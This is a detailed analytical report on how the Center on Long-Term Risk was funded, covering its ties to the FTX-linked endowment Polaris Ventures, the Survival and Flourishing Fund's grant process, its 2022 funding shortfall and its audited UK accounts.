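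A shortage of projects is a better explanation for 2019 than for later years. EAF's grants fund ran its first application round that year and made six grants worth $221,306. Another $600,000 went unspent, partly because EAF had failed to hire a grants analyst. EAF advised donors to support its own budget instead, for which it sought only $185,000, with a stretch goal of $700,000. A large funder would have found little to fund. But at the end of 2022, CLR sought between $750,000 and $3,180,000 and hoped for a grant from a large institution. The small size of s-risk projects was no barrier in itself, since the grants that Good Ventures lists for April 2022 include $28,320 and $40,000 for AI safety.

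Lukas Finnveden, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote a testimonial for CLR's appeal for 2023. He said that he had learned a lot from CLR's research and that he considered its focus areas the most important ones for reducing future suffering. He was speaking for himself, and a research analyst does not necessarily decide on grants. But his support makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy overlooked CLR because nobody there had read its work.

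The last possible reason is that s-risk research gained a specialist funder, later called Polaris Ventures, in the same year as the grant. If Open Philanthropy expected Polaris to fund any promising project, its own money would mostly have freed Polaris to spend elsewhere. Open Philanthropy has not given this as a reason either. Relying on Polaris would be sensible for a funder with many other causes, but it would leave CLR dependent on Polaris's money and judgment.

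## A dedicated endowment appears, 2019 to 2022

In 2019, the year of Open Philanthropy's grant, Ruairi Donnelly, an early employee of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, co-founded a grantmaking charity in Switzerland called the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR). By September 2021, its reported assets were about 300 times the Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR's) budget for that year. The charity changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022, according to the EA Forum wiki entry *Polaris Ventures*.

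CERR's *Transparency* page lists four board members for 2021: Donnelly as president, David Althaus as vice president, Jonas Vollmer and Daniel Kestenholz. The last three had worked for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) or helped to govern it. Althaus had sat on EAF's board. Vollmer directed the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) until June 2020, and Kestenholz worked part-time on its operations until the same year, according to CLR's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*.

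CERR's stated aim was to improve the quality of life of future generations. It promoted research in AI, game theory, ethics, and peace and conflict studies on the risks of new technologies and how to prevent them, according to business-monitor.ch's *Center for Emerging Risk Research* (2021). This included most of what CLR studied, but also much that has little to do with extreme suffering. A grant to help AI systems cooperate would fit the purpose even if no one expected it to prevent an s-risk.

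CERR was legally separate from both EAF and CLR, but some CLR staff were advising it by 2020 and began recommending grants in 2021. The CLR Fund remained independent of CERR. CLR had reserves of $950,000, far less than the roughly $45 million that CERR reportedly owned.

### Where the money came from

The best public evidence comes from a report that WSJ Pro Bankruptcy, a news service of *The Wall Street Journal*, published after FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarizes the report. When FTX launched in 2019, it offered early employees its new digital token, FTT, for 5 cents each. Public trading opened a few weeks later at $1. Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of his salary into about 11.2 million tokens and send them to the charity. At the opening price, they were worth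 about $11.2 million. The charity made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

According to a fuller account of the same report in CryptoPotato, a trade news site, most of the charity's wealth came from Donnelly's transfer. The *Journal* attributed this claim to people familiar with the matter. Donnelly left FTX later in 2020 to spend more time on the charity, which then began investing in AI companies. One of his colleagues also gave the charity FTT worth $30,000, according to Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin. If this account is right, CERR's funding base was extremely narrow, since most of its money came from one donor and one token.

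The charity's financial statements describe the tokens as a grant from FTX, but Halperin disputes this. He told the *Journal* that the tokens were his client's unpaid wages, and that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and had not been accused of misconduct. His statement appears in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, a notice from his law firm, Mintz. Both descriptions could be accurate, because an employer can pass part of an employee's pay to a charity at the employee's request. The difference can matter in a bankruptcy, where creditors can sometimes recover money that the failed company gave away.

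If Halperin is right, CERR's founding donor was an individual giving away part of his earnings, like many of EAF's early supporters, except that his gift grew enormously in value. CERR was not one of FTX's own two philanthropic arms, which were the FTX Foundation and the FTX Future Fund, according to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022).

None of these accounts cites a court ruling on the transfer or shows how much of CERR's later wealth came from tokens it kept and how much came from investing the proceeds of those it sold. They support the link to FTX well but don't establish exactly what share of the endowment came from it.

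### A fortune on paper

Successive versions of the EA Forum wiki entry put CERR's assets at about $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021, $550 million in September 2021 and $200 million in July 2022. These figures are rough. The source cited for the first is CLR's plans for 2021, which do not include CERR's assets. The 2021 figures may come from CERR's transparency page, which is among the entry's listed sources.

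The entry described the $550 million as "mostly illiquid". An asset is illiquid if its owner cannot sell it quickly for close to its stated value. Shares in a private company are a common example because they do not trade on a stock exchange and the company may restrict their sale. Their stated value usually reflects what a few investors paid in the latest funding round. According to EA Forum, CERR took part in the first two funding rounds of the AI company Anthropic.

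A digital token can also be illiquid for someone who owns a lot of it, even if small holders can sell theirs in seconds. A charity with 10 million tokens priced at $50 each would have $500 million on paper. If its own selling pushed the price down steadily to $10, it would get an average of $30 per token and raise only $300 million. Other large holders may want to sell at the same time, which would push the price down further. It is not publicly known how much FTT CERR still held in September 2021.

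Even a charity that could sell all its assets would rarely give everything away at once. If CERR had given away 5% of its assets each year, an illustrative rate, it could have granted $2.25 million a year based on its assets in late 2020, slightly more than CLR's whole budget for 2021. At the same rate, it could have granted $27.5 million a year based on its assets in September 2021, but only $10 million based on its assets the following July. A charity that had promised $27.5 million a year at the peak would have had to break its promises or sell assets at a bad time.

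CERR's reported assets fell by $350 million in those ten months. Its known commitments from 2021 total about $19 million, less than 6% of the fall, and it had announced most of that before September. Unless CERR also made very large unreported grants, most of the loss must have come from falling prices or more cautious valuations. The fall came before FTX's collapse, which froze about $30 million more of CERR's money.

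### Most of the grants went to cooperative AI

CERR's largest known commitment was $15 million to establish the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), which a commentary in the journal *Nature* announced on 4 May 2021. CAIF supports research on what it calls the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. For example, two companies that let AI systems negotiate for them could both end up worse off if the systems can't make credible promises or agree on what counts as fair. CAIF named five prospective trustees, including Donnelly and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

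In September 2021 CERR committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University for the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL). The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer moved there from Duke University to lead it. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcements*, the lab's goal is to develop a version of game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions, that suits advanced AI agents acting on their own. Conitzer told the university that few independent AI systems interacted with one another at the time, but that he expected many more to.

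Carnegie Mellon University's *Expert in Ethics and AI Joins CMU Faculty This Fall* lists a second donor to the lab, CAIF, which gave $500,000 as its first major grant. If CERR and CAIF count as separate funders, they supplied 86% and 14% of the $3.5 million, so H is about 0.76. But CAIF itself started with CERR's money, and counting both gifts as CERR's raises H to 1.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received much less. CERR granted it around $1.24 million in 2021, according to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*. The table compares the three commitments with CLR's 2022 budget of CHF 236,000 a month, or about $3.1 million for the year.

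| Recipient | CERR's commitment | Equivalent in years of CLR's 2022 budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAIF | $15,000,000 | 4.9 |
| FOCAL | $3,000,000 | 1.0 |
| CLR, grants in 2021 | $1,240,000 | 0.4 |

CLR got about 6% of the total. The gap was somewhat smaller than this suggests, because CAIF and FOCAL could spread their money over several years, while CLR could hope for another grant the next year. Still, the $15 million for CAIF alone would have funded CLR for nearly five years, even at a budget that had just grown substantially.

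CLR reported that CERR made the grants to CAIF and FOCAL partly on CLR's recommendation, so the grants don't mean that CERR passed over s-risk research against the wishes of the people doing it. CLR mainly researched conflict between AI systems, and it had said in 2020 that it wanted to build a field around the subject. Academic computer scientists could join that field without accepting the moral and empirical beliefs behind s-risk work. CLR had also been looking into founding a university institute, possibly on decision theory and AI, because it thought an institute would have more prestige and could attract different researchers.

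CLR could not easily have used $18 million itself. It had about ten full-time posts at the end of 2020 and about fourteen a year later. In 2020 it also concluded that it needed to do more of its own research before it could greatly increase its grantmaking on bargaining between AI systems or on malevolent people. A funder with hundreds of millions on paper therefore had reason to look beyond s-risk organizations, even if preventing s-risks was its main goal.

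It is hard to say how much the cooperative AI grants reduce s-risks. Better cooperation between AI systems might prevent the kind of conflict CLR worries about. But CAIF and FOCAL choose projects that contribute to cooperation, and some of these may do little to prevent extreme suffering. Counting all $18 million as s-risk funding would make the cause look several times better funded than it was.

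### How much CLR depended on CERR

In December 2020 CLR wrote that CERR had committed to contribute roughly its "fair share", which would not cover all of CLR's expenses. The commitments lengthened CLR's runway from about 6.5 to 7.3 months, which implies they were worth about $120,000. The grants that followed in 2021 were ten times larger.

CLR's 2021 budget was $1,830,000. If its income had matched this, CERR would have supplied 68%, and CLR would have had at most about 2.2 effective funders. CLR probably received more, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, had also promised it about CHF 1.2 million. If these two funders supplied nearly all of CLR's income, the effective number was still about two. The new endowment therefore gave CLR more money, but apparently from fewer people, since the comparable estimates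 were about eight for EAF at the end of 2018 and at most four after Open Philanthropy's grant.

CLR's budget also grew by about two thirds in dollars from 2021 to 2022. CLR attributed most of the growth in its costs since leaving Berlin to higher salaries in London, and it was also hiring. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* credits CERR as the main reason for its good financial position.

### The people on both sides

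Every member of the board that CERR listed in 2021 also worked for CLR or sat on its board at some point.

| Person | Role at CERR in 2021 | Roles at CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Ruairi Donnelly | President | Chair of the board until July 2023 |
| David Althaus | Vice president | Board member until December 2021 |
| Jonas Vollmer | Board member | Director until June 2020, trustee of the UK charity from July 2021 |
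| Daniel Kestenholz | Board member | Part-time operations analyst until 2020, trustee of the UK charity from July to September 2021 |

The overlap was greatest when CLR set up its independent UK charity. Its first three trustees, Donnelly, Vollmer and Kestenholz, were all appointed on 7 July 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual report and financial statements*. For about two months, the charity seems to have had no trustee from outside CERR's board. This probably mattered little in practice, because EAF was still running CLR's operations. By the end of the year, other trustees had joined and Kestenholz had left. Donnelly resigned on 3 July 2023, after almost two years as chair.

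CLR disclosed these ties. It named Donnelly as chair in its public review of 2021, and it reported in its accounts that Polaris had funded it, that it had advised on Polaris's grants, and that it had received payments from related parties.

CLR said its board's main role was to decide the organization's leadership and structure, settle the most serious internal conflicts, and advise the leadership. A researcher with a serious complaint about CLR's management might therefore have had to take it to a board whose chair also ran one of CLR's two largest funders. CLR reported that staff generally thought the board was effective, though they disagreed about how well it had resolved one incident.

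### The case for closeness

Funders need some way to judge what they are paying for. CLR kept much of its research private and admitted that this research was not systematically evaluated, especially by outside experts. As chair, Donnelly could see how CLR made decisions and spent its money, and Vollmer had run the organization.

Shared staff and advisers also let CERR act quickly. It could draw on CLR's researchers, who already knew the field, whereas the lack of a grants analyst had held back EAF's fund in 2019. After CERR committed its $15 million, three CLR staff formed a team to set up CAIF, and a doctoral student from CLR's 2021 summer fellowship joined them. A funder without these contacts would have had to find people to run the new foundation before it could make grants.

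Trust may matter even more for a cause that many donors find strange. A funder that already cares about extreme suffering doesn't need a different justification for the work and is less likely to withdraw over one awkward article. Open Philanthropy had supported EAF while hoping to change how it wrote about the future, but nothing suggests that CERR wanted a similar change.

However, CLR kept EAF's communication guidelines even with CERR's money. It postponed the reassessment planned for the end of 2020 and, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, extended its commitment until at least the end of 2022. By then Open Philanthropy's two-year grant had run out and CLR had other large funders. This is some evidence that CLR valued the guidelines for more than money, though it may also have hoped for another grant.

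### The case against it

CLR was satisfied with the size and rigour of its recommendations to CERR, but said that it had failed to investigate causes and interventions systematically. Instead, it usually looked into opportunities that it "learned about through our existing network".

FOCAL fits this description. In 2020 Conitzer wrote a paper with Caspar Oesterheld, a former researcher at CLR's predecessor, and in 2021 the CLR Fund gave Oesterheld a scholarship for graduate study. The lab may well have been an excellent choice, and Carnegie Mellon had its own reasons for hiring Conitzer, who had earned his doctorate there and become a leading researcher. But a funder that found its grantees through a different network might have compared his proposal with others CLR had never heard of.

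The overlap also weakened the check that a funder normally provides. If CLR's research had been going badly, CERR would have had to learn this from CLR's staff or from a chair who shared responsibility for the organization. CLR required all its decisions to follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Such a policy can keep a trustee out of a vote, but it doesn't bring in the judgement of someone with no ties to either organization.

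CLR's finances were also fragile. It warned in its review of 2021 that it "might face serious difficulties" maintaining its operations without CERR's continued support. In early December 2021 it had net assets of CHF 2,073,000, enough for 8.8 months at its 2022 budget. But about CHF 1.2 million of this from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about CHF 270,000 from CERR had not yet been paid. Without those sums CLR had CHF 602,000, enough for about two and a half months.

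## Grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Jaan Tallinn

In December 2021, most of the money that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was expecting but had not yet received was due from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, which eBay bought in 2005. Tallinn has since invested in cryptocurrency and AI companies, and he has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety.

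Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects applications, recruits people to assess them and recommends grants to donors. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that had received the money from him. Other donors have joined some rounds, but until 2026 Tallinn alone funded the grants to CLR.

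SFF's stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life, which is broad enough to include work on s-risks. Tallinn publishes his priorities to guide the assessors, but they may support applications outside those priorities. The assessors change regularly, so an applicant may face a largely new group each time.

### What CLR received

The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists four awards to CLR. The table compares them with the total for each round, taken from *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and the fund's later notices.

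| Round | Funder | Award to CLR | Whole round | CLR's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn | $1,218,000 | $9.61 million | 12.7% |
| First half of 2023 | Tallinn | $1,327,000 | $21 million | 6.3% |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $200,000 | $34.92 million | 0.6% |
| 2026, main round | Tallinn ($207,000) and Dustin Moskovitz ($155,000) | $362,000 | $63.64 million | 0.6% |
| Total | | $3,107,000 | $129.17 million | 2.4% |

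Tallinn supplied 95% of the total. All four awards were for general support. The 2021 award went through Effective Altruism Foundation, Inc., and the others went directly to CLR.

SFF lists no award to the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), and none to the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) for anything except CLR. Two other recipients work on related subjects, but SFF does not state an s-risk purpose for either. The Sentience Institute, which grew out of an EAF project, received $50,000 in 2022. Compassion in Machine Learning received $83,000 in 2025, mostly as a promise to match other donations, and $457,000 in 2026, which was more than CLR got that year.

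Tallinn has said that about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the list, so he may have supported s-risk work in other ways, though no such gift is known. CLR received nothing in either round of 2022, in the second round of 2023 or in 2024, but the list shows only successful applicants, so CLR may not have applied every time.

At first CLR was one of SFF's largest grantees. Its 2021 award was the second largest in the round, behind a grant to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and projects. Its 2023 award was the fourth largest. The 2025 round was more than three and a half times as big as the late 2021 round, but CLR's award was about five sixths smaller.

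Some decline in CLR's share was to be expected, because 12.7% of the 2025 round would have been about $4.4 million, a lot for a small research group to spend well. But this does not explain why the dollar amount of its award also fell, from $1,327,000 to $200,000.

### How valuations become grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls its method the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders first agree on four to twelve assessors, called recommenders, for each round. The recommenders read the applications, and then they and the funders use an app to work out the grants over a series of meetings.

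For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve showing the marginal value of money, or how much good the next dollar would do. The curve normally slopes downward. An organization might need its first dollars to keep a researcher employed but spend its last on an optional conference. In 2021 recommenders defined each curve with three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the curve bent in between.

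The app then simulates how the recommenders would spend the money. In the 2021 version, the simulated recommenders took turns, each assigning $1,000 to whichever organization that recommender valued most at the margin. The recommenders look at the results, discuss their disagreements and revise their curves. The funder also enters curves for the recommenders, which determine how much money each one directs. The funder can adjust the final amounts and may decline to make any grant.

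An invented case with one recommender shows how the money is divided. Amounts are in thousands of dollars, q is what an organization has received so far, and the budget is 300. The marginal values are:

- Organization A: 1 − q/400
- Organization B: 0.8 − q/400

A gets the first 80 because its next dollar is worth more than B's until A's marginal value falls to 0.8. After that, their marginal values stay equal as each gets half of the remaining 220. A ends with 190 and B with 110. The next dollar would be worth 0.525 at either organization, so moving money between them would not increase the total value.

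The method tends to give less to organizations that can't use much money. In the invented case, B could use up to 320 before further money became worthless. If it could use only 160, its marginal value would be 0.8 − q/200, and it would get about 73 instead of 110, even though its first dollar would be worth the same. A small research group can face this problem if recommenders doubt that it could hire quickly.

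### Why a grant can disappear

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) says that the system generally favours applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund. This helps unusual causes get money without persuading a majority, but it also makes the money unreliable.

Suppose that B in the invented case works on s-risks and that only this recommender wants to fund it. If she does not take part in the next round, B gets nothing, even if its work has improved and the total budget has grown. B can also lose its grant even if she stays on the panel and her opinion of it does not change. If she has only 80 to give, all of it goes to A. If she has 300 but three more organizations as good as A apply, the four can absorb 320 before another dollar to them is worth no more than B's first dollar, so B again gets nothing.

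Competition for SFF's money increased. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, saw few great opportunities in 2021. In *The Big Nonprofits Post*, Mowshowitz (2024) reported more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and their quality was consistently higher. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) found still more good applicants, many of them outgrowing SFF's ability to support them. CLR's large award in 2021 therefore came when good applicants were scarce. However, SFF's budget was also growing, so competition explains the later fall only if the number of good applicants grew faster than the budget.

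Only a few recommenders may have been behind CLR's 2025 award. Twelve recommenders worked in three tracks, Main, Freedom and Fairness. SFF also created a simulated thirteenth recommender by averaging the others' valuations.

| Source of the recommendation | Total recommended in 2025 | Amount for CLR |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six recommenders | $14.97 million | $0 |
| Freedom Track, three recommenders | $13.99 million | $83,000 |
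| Fairness Track, three recommenders | $1.8 million | $0 |
| Simulated average recommender | $3.58 million | $117,000 |

More than half of CLR's money came from the simulated recommender, which directed only about a tenth of the round's total. Several recommenders may have valued CLR moderately without ranking it near the top, or a single recommender with a very high opinion of it may have raised the average. The published figures don't show which happened.

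SFF guarantees consideration only to applicants approved for a Speculation Grant, an advance made before the round is complete. CLR's entry for 2025 shows no such grant, so CLR may not have been sure that anyone would consider its application.

More money from Tallinn would probably not have helped CLR much that year. SFF reran the simulation with an extra $5 million and an extra $15 million. Its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the organizations that would have gained at least $100,000 or at least a tenth of their request. CLR is not listed, so even an extra $15 million for the round would have brought it less than $100,000.

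The recommenders' valuations therefore limited CLR's award more than the budget did. This may be because they expected CLR's specialist funder to cover its costs, as Open Philanthropy perhaps did, rather than because they thought poorly of its research.

In 2026 CLR's award rose by 81% and the round grew by 82%, so CLR's share stayed about the same. SFF had expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in that round but recommended more than twice the upper figure. An organization that budgets a year ahead cannot predict the size of the next round or who will judge it.

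### Grants that might do harm

Tallinn was asked online whether the safety work he had funded made up for the extra competition his investments in AI companies might have encouraged. He replied that uncertainty about whether something does good or harm is "a recurring discussion topic" in SFF's debates. The problem also applies to s-risks, though he was not speaking about them.

EAF had worried that careless writing about terrible futures could lead some readers to extreme conclusions. Technical work carries dangers too. A study of how AI systems might threaten one another could help prevent such threats, but it could also give ideas to someone who wanted to make them.

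When a project could plausibly do good or harm, a small disagreement about the odds can decide whether it looks worth funding. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a grant has probability p of doing one unit of good and otherwise does one unit of harm. Its expected value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. A recommender who puts p at 60% expects a gain of 0.2, while one who puts it at 45% expects a loss of 0.1. Both may care equally about preventing s-risks, but only the first would recommend a grant. If the only risk were that the project would do nothing, the same disagreement would change the size of the grant but not whether to make one.

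Mowshowitz had this kind of doubt about CLR in 2021. He liked the details of its work better than most of what he was reading, but he thought concern about s-risks was at the time a bigger problem than s-risks themselves. He eventually decided the grant was worth making, partly because CLR had a reasonable plan for limiting the danger. He did not describe the plan, but it may well have included the communication guidelines that CLR had kept from EAF. If so, the guidelines that EAF hoped would attract major funders such as Open Philanthropy also helped CLR with Tallinn's recommenders.

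Under the 2021 software, a recommender who thought an organization was dangerous could decline to fund it and try to persuade the others, but could not cancel out an enthusiastic recommender's support. This probably helps s-risk groups, since they need only one recommender who considers their work beneficial. By 2025 recommenders could publicly object to an award, and did so for two organizations, neither of which was CLR.

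### A separate judgment, but similar fortunes

SFF's recommenders had to declare any ties to applicants, and in 2021 those with a conflict of interest could answer questions about an organization but could not direct money to it. CLR's SFF award that year is therefore better evidence of outside support than a grant from the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), whose board overlapped with CLR's. The award is still weak evidence about the quality of CLR's research, because the recommenders had little time for each application and relied heavily on impressions they already had.

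Moskovitz, CLR's second SFF funder, paid 43% of its 2026 award. Because he had also funded Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant, the main change was that SFF's recommenders, rather than Open Philanthropy's staff, assessed CLR's work.

SFF has also tried to make its grantees less dependent on it. In 2025 it began offering part of its money as matching pledges, which pay out only when an organization raises money elsewhere. An organization with a one-to-one pledge of $100,000, for example, must raise $100,000 from other donors to collect the full amount. Applicants who chose this option in 2025 got a boost in the evaluation. CLR received no matching pledge in 2025 or 2026, and SFF does not say whether CLR asked for one. A pledge would have given CLR a reason to look for new donors, but it would have been riskier than an ordinary grant if CLR could find only a few.

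In 2021 CLR relied about equally on CERR and Tallinn, but both had ties to cryptocurrency and had invested in Anthropic. Tallinn has said that his giving rises and falls with his wealth and depends on crypto prices and how much he can readily sell. If CERR and Tallinn were CLR's only funders, and their giving had an assumed correlation of 0.8, CLR's income would typically swing only about 5% less than with one funder, compared with 29% less if their giving were independent.

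The first real test suggests the correlation was lower than that. CERR's reported assets fell by almost two thirds between September 2021 and July 2022, while SFF's grants fell only from $19.4 million in 2021 to $18.1 million in 2022. Tallinn's giving through SFF held up fairly well, but none of SFF's 2022 grants were for CLR.

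## The shortfall of 2022 and what the audited accounts show

By December 2022 CLR was short of money. On 8 December Stefan Torges, a former EAF director who now ran CLR's operations, appealed for donations on the Effective Altruism Forum (Torges 2022, *Center on Long-Term Risk*).

The Center on Long-Term Risk attributed a short-term funding shortfall to "recent events". It had cut its planned 2023 budget by 30%, and staff had volunteered for pay cuts. With these and other savings, it had enough money to operate for six months.

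| Goal | Amount sought | Runway | What it would allow | Implied spending per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | $750,000 | 9 months | Time to seek a grant from a large institution | $250,000 |
| Main | $2,170,000 | 12 months | Reversing some of the cuts | $306,000 |
| Stretch | $3,180,000 | 15 months | A slightly larger team | $312,000 |

CLR did not publish the figures in the last column, but they can be calculated from the other columns if CLR set all three goals in the same way. Raising $750,000 for three more months implies spending of $250,000 a month, so the six months of funding already in hand came to $1.5 million. Adding the main goal of $2,170,000 and dividing by 12 months gives $306,000 a month. The same method gives $312,000 a month for the stretch goal.

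On these figures, the original budget for 2023 was about $357,000 a month, or $4.3 million for the year. The reduced budget was about $3 million, close to the $3.1 million that CLR had budgeted for 2022, so the cut mostly cancelled planned growth. Still, some employees had given up part of their pay, and even reaching the stretch goal would have left spending about 13% below the original plan.

A reader asked the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) whether a $1,000 gift would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. CLR replied that this could happen only if it became insolvent in the short term, which it called "very unlikely". If it missed even the minimal goal, it might have to downsize.

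### FTX and the "recent events"

FTX had filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and its customers could no longer withdraw their money. The timing suggests that "recent events" refers to FTX, but CLR did not name the exchange in the appeal or in its accounts for the period. Neither CLR nor any of its funders is known to have publicly attributed the shortfall to the collapse.

The most likely connection is through Polaris Ventures, whose endowment began with FTX tokens. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec's charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* (2023) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that about $30 million of Polaris's roughly $150 million was stuck on FTX. Ruairi Donnelly, who had co-founded Polaris and still chaired CLR's board, was trying to sell the rights to the account for a fraction of the $30 million. A year earlier, CLR had warned that it might struggle to keep operating without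 the endowment's support.

The frozen money can't be the whole explanation. Polaris still had about $120 million elsewhere, enough to pay for CLR's reduced budget for 40 years if it could have sold everything at its stated value. But much of the endowment was hard to sell, and its reported value had fallen by $350 million before FTX failed. Polaris may have been reconsidering its grants for months.

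Polaris may also have worried about having to give money back. In December 2022, according to CryptoSlate, FTX's bankruptcy managers said they would arrange for charities to return donations, and would sue those that refused, seeking interest as well. Effective Ventures, a British charity, later repaid $4.3 million, everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022, according to Civil Society's *Charity agrees to repay millions to failed US crypto platform's estate* (2024). Whether Polaris's tokens had been a donation from FTX was in dispute, and none of these reports mentions a claim against Polaris. But if Polaris feared a claim, it had a reason to hold on to its cash, because it could not have known in December 2022 how large the claim might be.

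One reader commented under the appeal that CLR might "have a big donor again in the future". This suggests the reader thought CLR had lost a major donor, but they did not name the donor or claim inside knowledge.

FTX's collapse probably contributed to the shortfall, most likely by making Polaris smaller or more cautious. How much it contributed is unknown. CLR could have been short of money that winter anyway, given the earlier fall in the endowment and the lack of a grant from Tallinn that year.

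### What the two appeals raised

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2022* (2022) lists 19 gifts in four currencies, worth about $1.5 million at the exchange rates of the time. That was twice the minimal goal but well short of the main one. With spending at $250,000 a month, the gifts paid for about six more months.

Two anonymous gifts, of $1,000,000 and €387,000, made up about 93% of the total. The other 17 gifts added up to roughly $110,000, less than two weeks of spending. H for the appeal is about 0.51, so the 19 gifts amounted to about two effective donors. Without the $1,000,000 gift, CLR would have missed its minimal goal.

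In late 2023 Jesse Clifton, CLR's new executive director, made a less urgent appeal than the year before, asking for money to grow rather than to buy time. CLR was $770,000 short of its target budget for 2024, which would pay for more researchers, a larger summer fellowship and more computing. It planned to raise money separately for a possible office in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fundraiser 2023* (2023) lists only four gifts, all anonymous: €350,000, $200,000, $50,000 and £30. Together they were worth about $630,000, roughly four fifths of the target. The effective number of donors was again about two. The large euro gifts in the two years may have come from the same person, but nothing published confirms this.

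When asked whether money or talent was the tighter constraint, CLR said that both were important and that giving around $100,000 a year could be very valuable "given the current funding landscape". That would have covered only about 3% of CLR's annual spending, but very few people were giving that much through the public appeals.

### Three sets of accounts

The independent UK charity published its first audited accounts in October 2023. The table combines the Center on Long-Term Risk's figures for July 2021 to December 2022 with those for the next two years.

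| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | £3,375,081 | £3,043,328 | £2,310,362 |
| Received from related parties | £2,731,439 | £1,631,234 | £471,584 |
| Related parties' share of income | 81% | 54% | 20% |
| Direct donations | £18,774 | £8,904 | £172,252 |
| Total spending | £1,720,947 | £2,007,736 | £2,355,759 |
| Surplus or deficit | £1,654,134 | £1,035,592 | −£45,397 |
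| Cash at the end of the period | £914,356 | £2,070,934 | £2,520,823 |

It is doubtful that CLR's income shrank every year or that it stopped relying on funders with ties to its board, though a quick reading could suggest both.

The first column covers almost 18 months, which is easy to miss because the Charity Commission's *Financial history* lists the period by its closing date, next to two ordinary years. Income of £3.38 million over that period averages about £2.27 million a year. On that basis, income rose by a third in 2023 and returned to about its earlier level in 2024.

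Spreading the figures evenly across the period may also be wrong. EAF still ran CLR's operations until the end of 2021, so the new charity probably spent little before 2022. CLR estimated three months of spending at its 2022 rate to be about £430,000, exactly a quarter of what it spent in the whole period, so it was treating nearly 18 months of spending as one year's. The income is harder to date, because CLR does not show how much arrived in 2021.

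### How a surplus could leave CLR short of money

According to these accounts, CLR ended 2022 with a surplus of £1.65 million, weeks after telling donors about a shortfall. These are consistent because a surplus is income minus spending over a past period, while CLR was worried about whether it could pay its staff the following summer.

Some of the surplus probably came from donations made in earlier years. The UK charity's accounts started at zero, so any money EAF transferred to it counted as income, even if donors had given it years before. CLR had net assets of about £1.7 million in early December 2021, and the UK charity had £1.65 million a year later. If EAF transferred most of the earlier sum, CLR as a whole gained nothing during the year.

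What it owned had changed, however. At the end of 2022 the £1,654,134 consisted of:

- £914,356 in cash
- £277,973 in money owed to CLR and bills it had paid in advance
- £569,634 in office improvements, furniture and equipment
- minus £107,829 that CLR owed to others

CLR had moved into a new London office and spent £567,354 on improving it. The £607,975 that it spent on the office and equipment was no longer available for salaries. That sum would have covered more than four months of spending at the 2022 rate.

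Center on Long-Term Risk's *Budget* for 2022 left little room for the building improvements. CLR planned £2 million of general income and £1.95 million of costs, including just £8,000 for depreciation of building improvements. CLR may still have known that the work was coming, because a project finished late in the year would add little depreciation that year. But the planned surplus of £54,446 was less than a tenth of what the improvements cost. Staff costs were about £390,000 below budget, which made up much of the difference.

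CLR also could not spend £118,787 of its cash on salaries, because donors had given that money to the CLR Fund for grants to outside researchers. Subtracting this and CLR's debts leaves about £688,000, or 4.8 months of spending at the 2022 rate. Including the money owed to CLR and its prepaid bills raises the total to 6.7 months. This is close to the runway CLR gave in its appeal, though the appeal used a different budget and perhaps counted money that EAF still held.

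CLR had also signed leases that committed it to paying £711,506, of which £388,094 was due in 2023. It could not ask a landlord to accept less money, as it could its staff. Under the accounting rules of the time, these commitments appeared in a note to the accounts and did not reduce the surplus.

CLR records a grant as income once it is entitled to the money and will probably receive it. If a funder had discussed a grant for 2023 and then postponed it, CLR would have had a shortfall against its plans without any loss in its 2022 accounts. Such a delay would fit the appeal's wording, though CLR never described one.

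CLR nevertheless met its reserve targets on 31 December 2022. Its policy was to keep at least three months of spending in its bank accounts, and at least six months counting money that was owed or promised to it or held for it elsewhere. In the appeal, though, CLR treated 12 months as comfortable.

### Who the related parties were

CLR did not name the related parties that gave it £2.73 million in the first period. Polaris is an obvious candidate, since Donnelly helped lead both. If Polaris gave the whole amount, H was at least 0.65 and CLR had at most about 1.5 effective funders.

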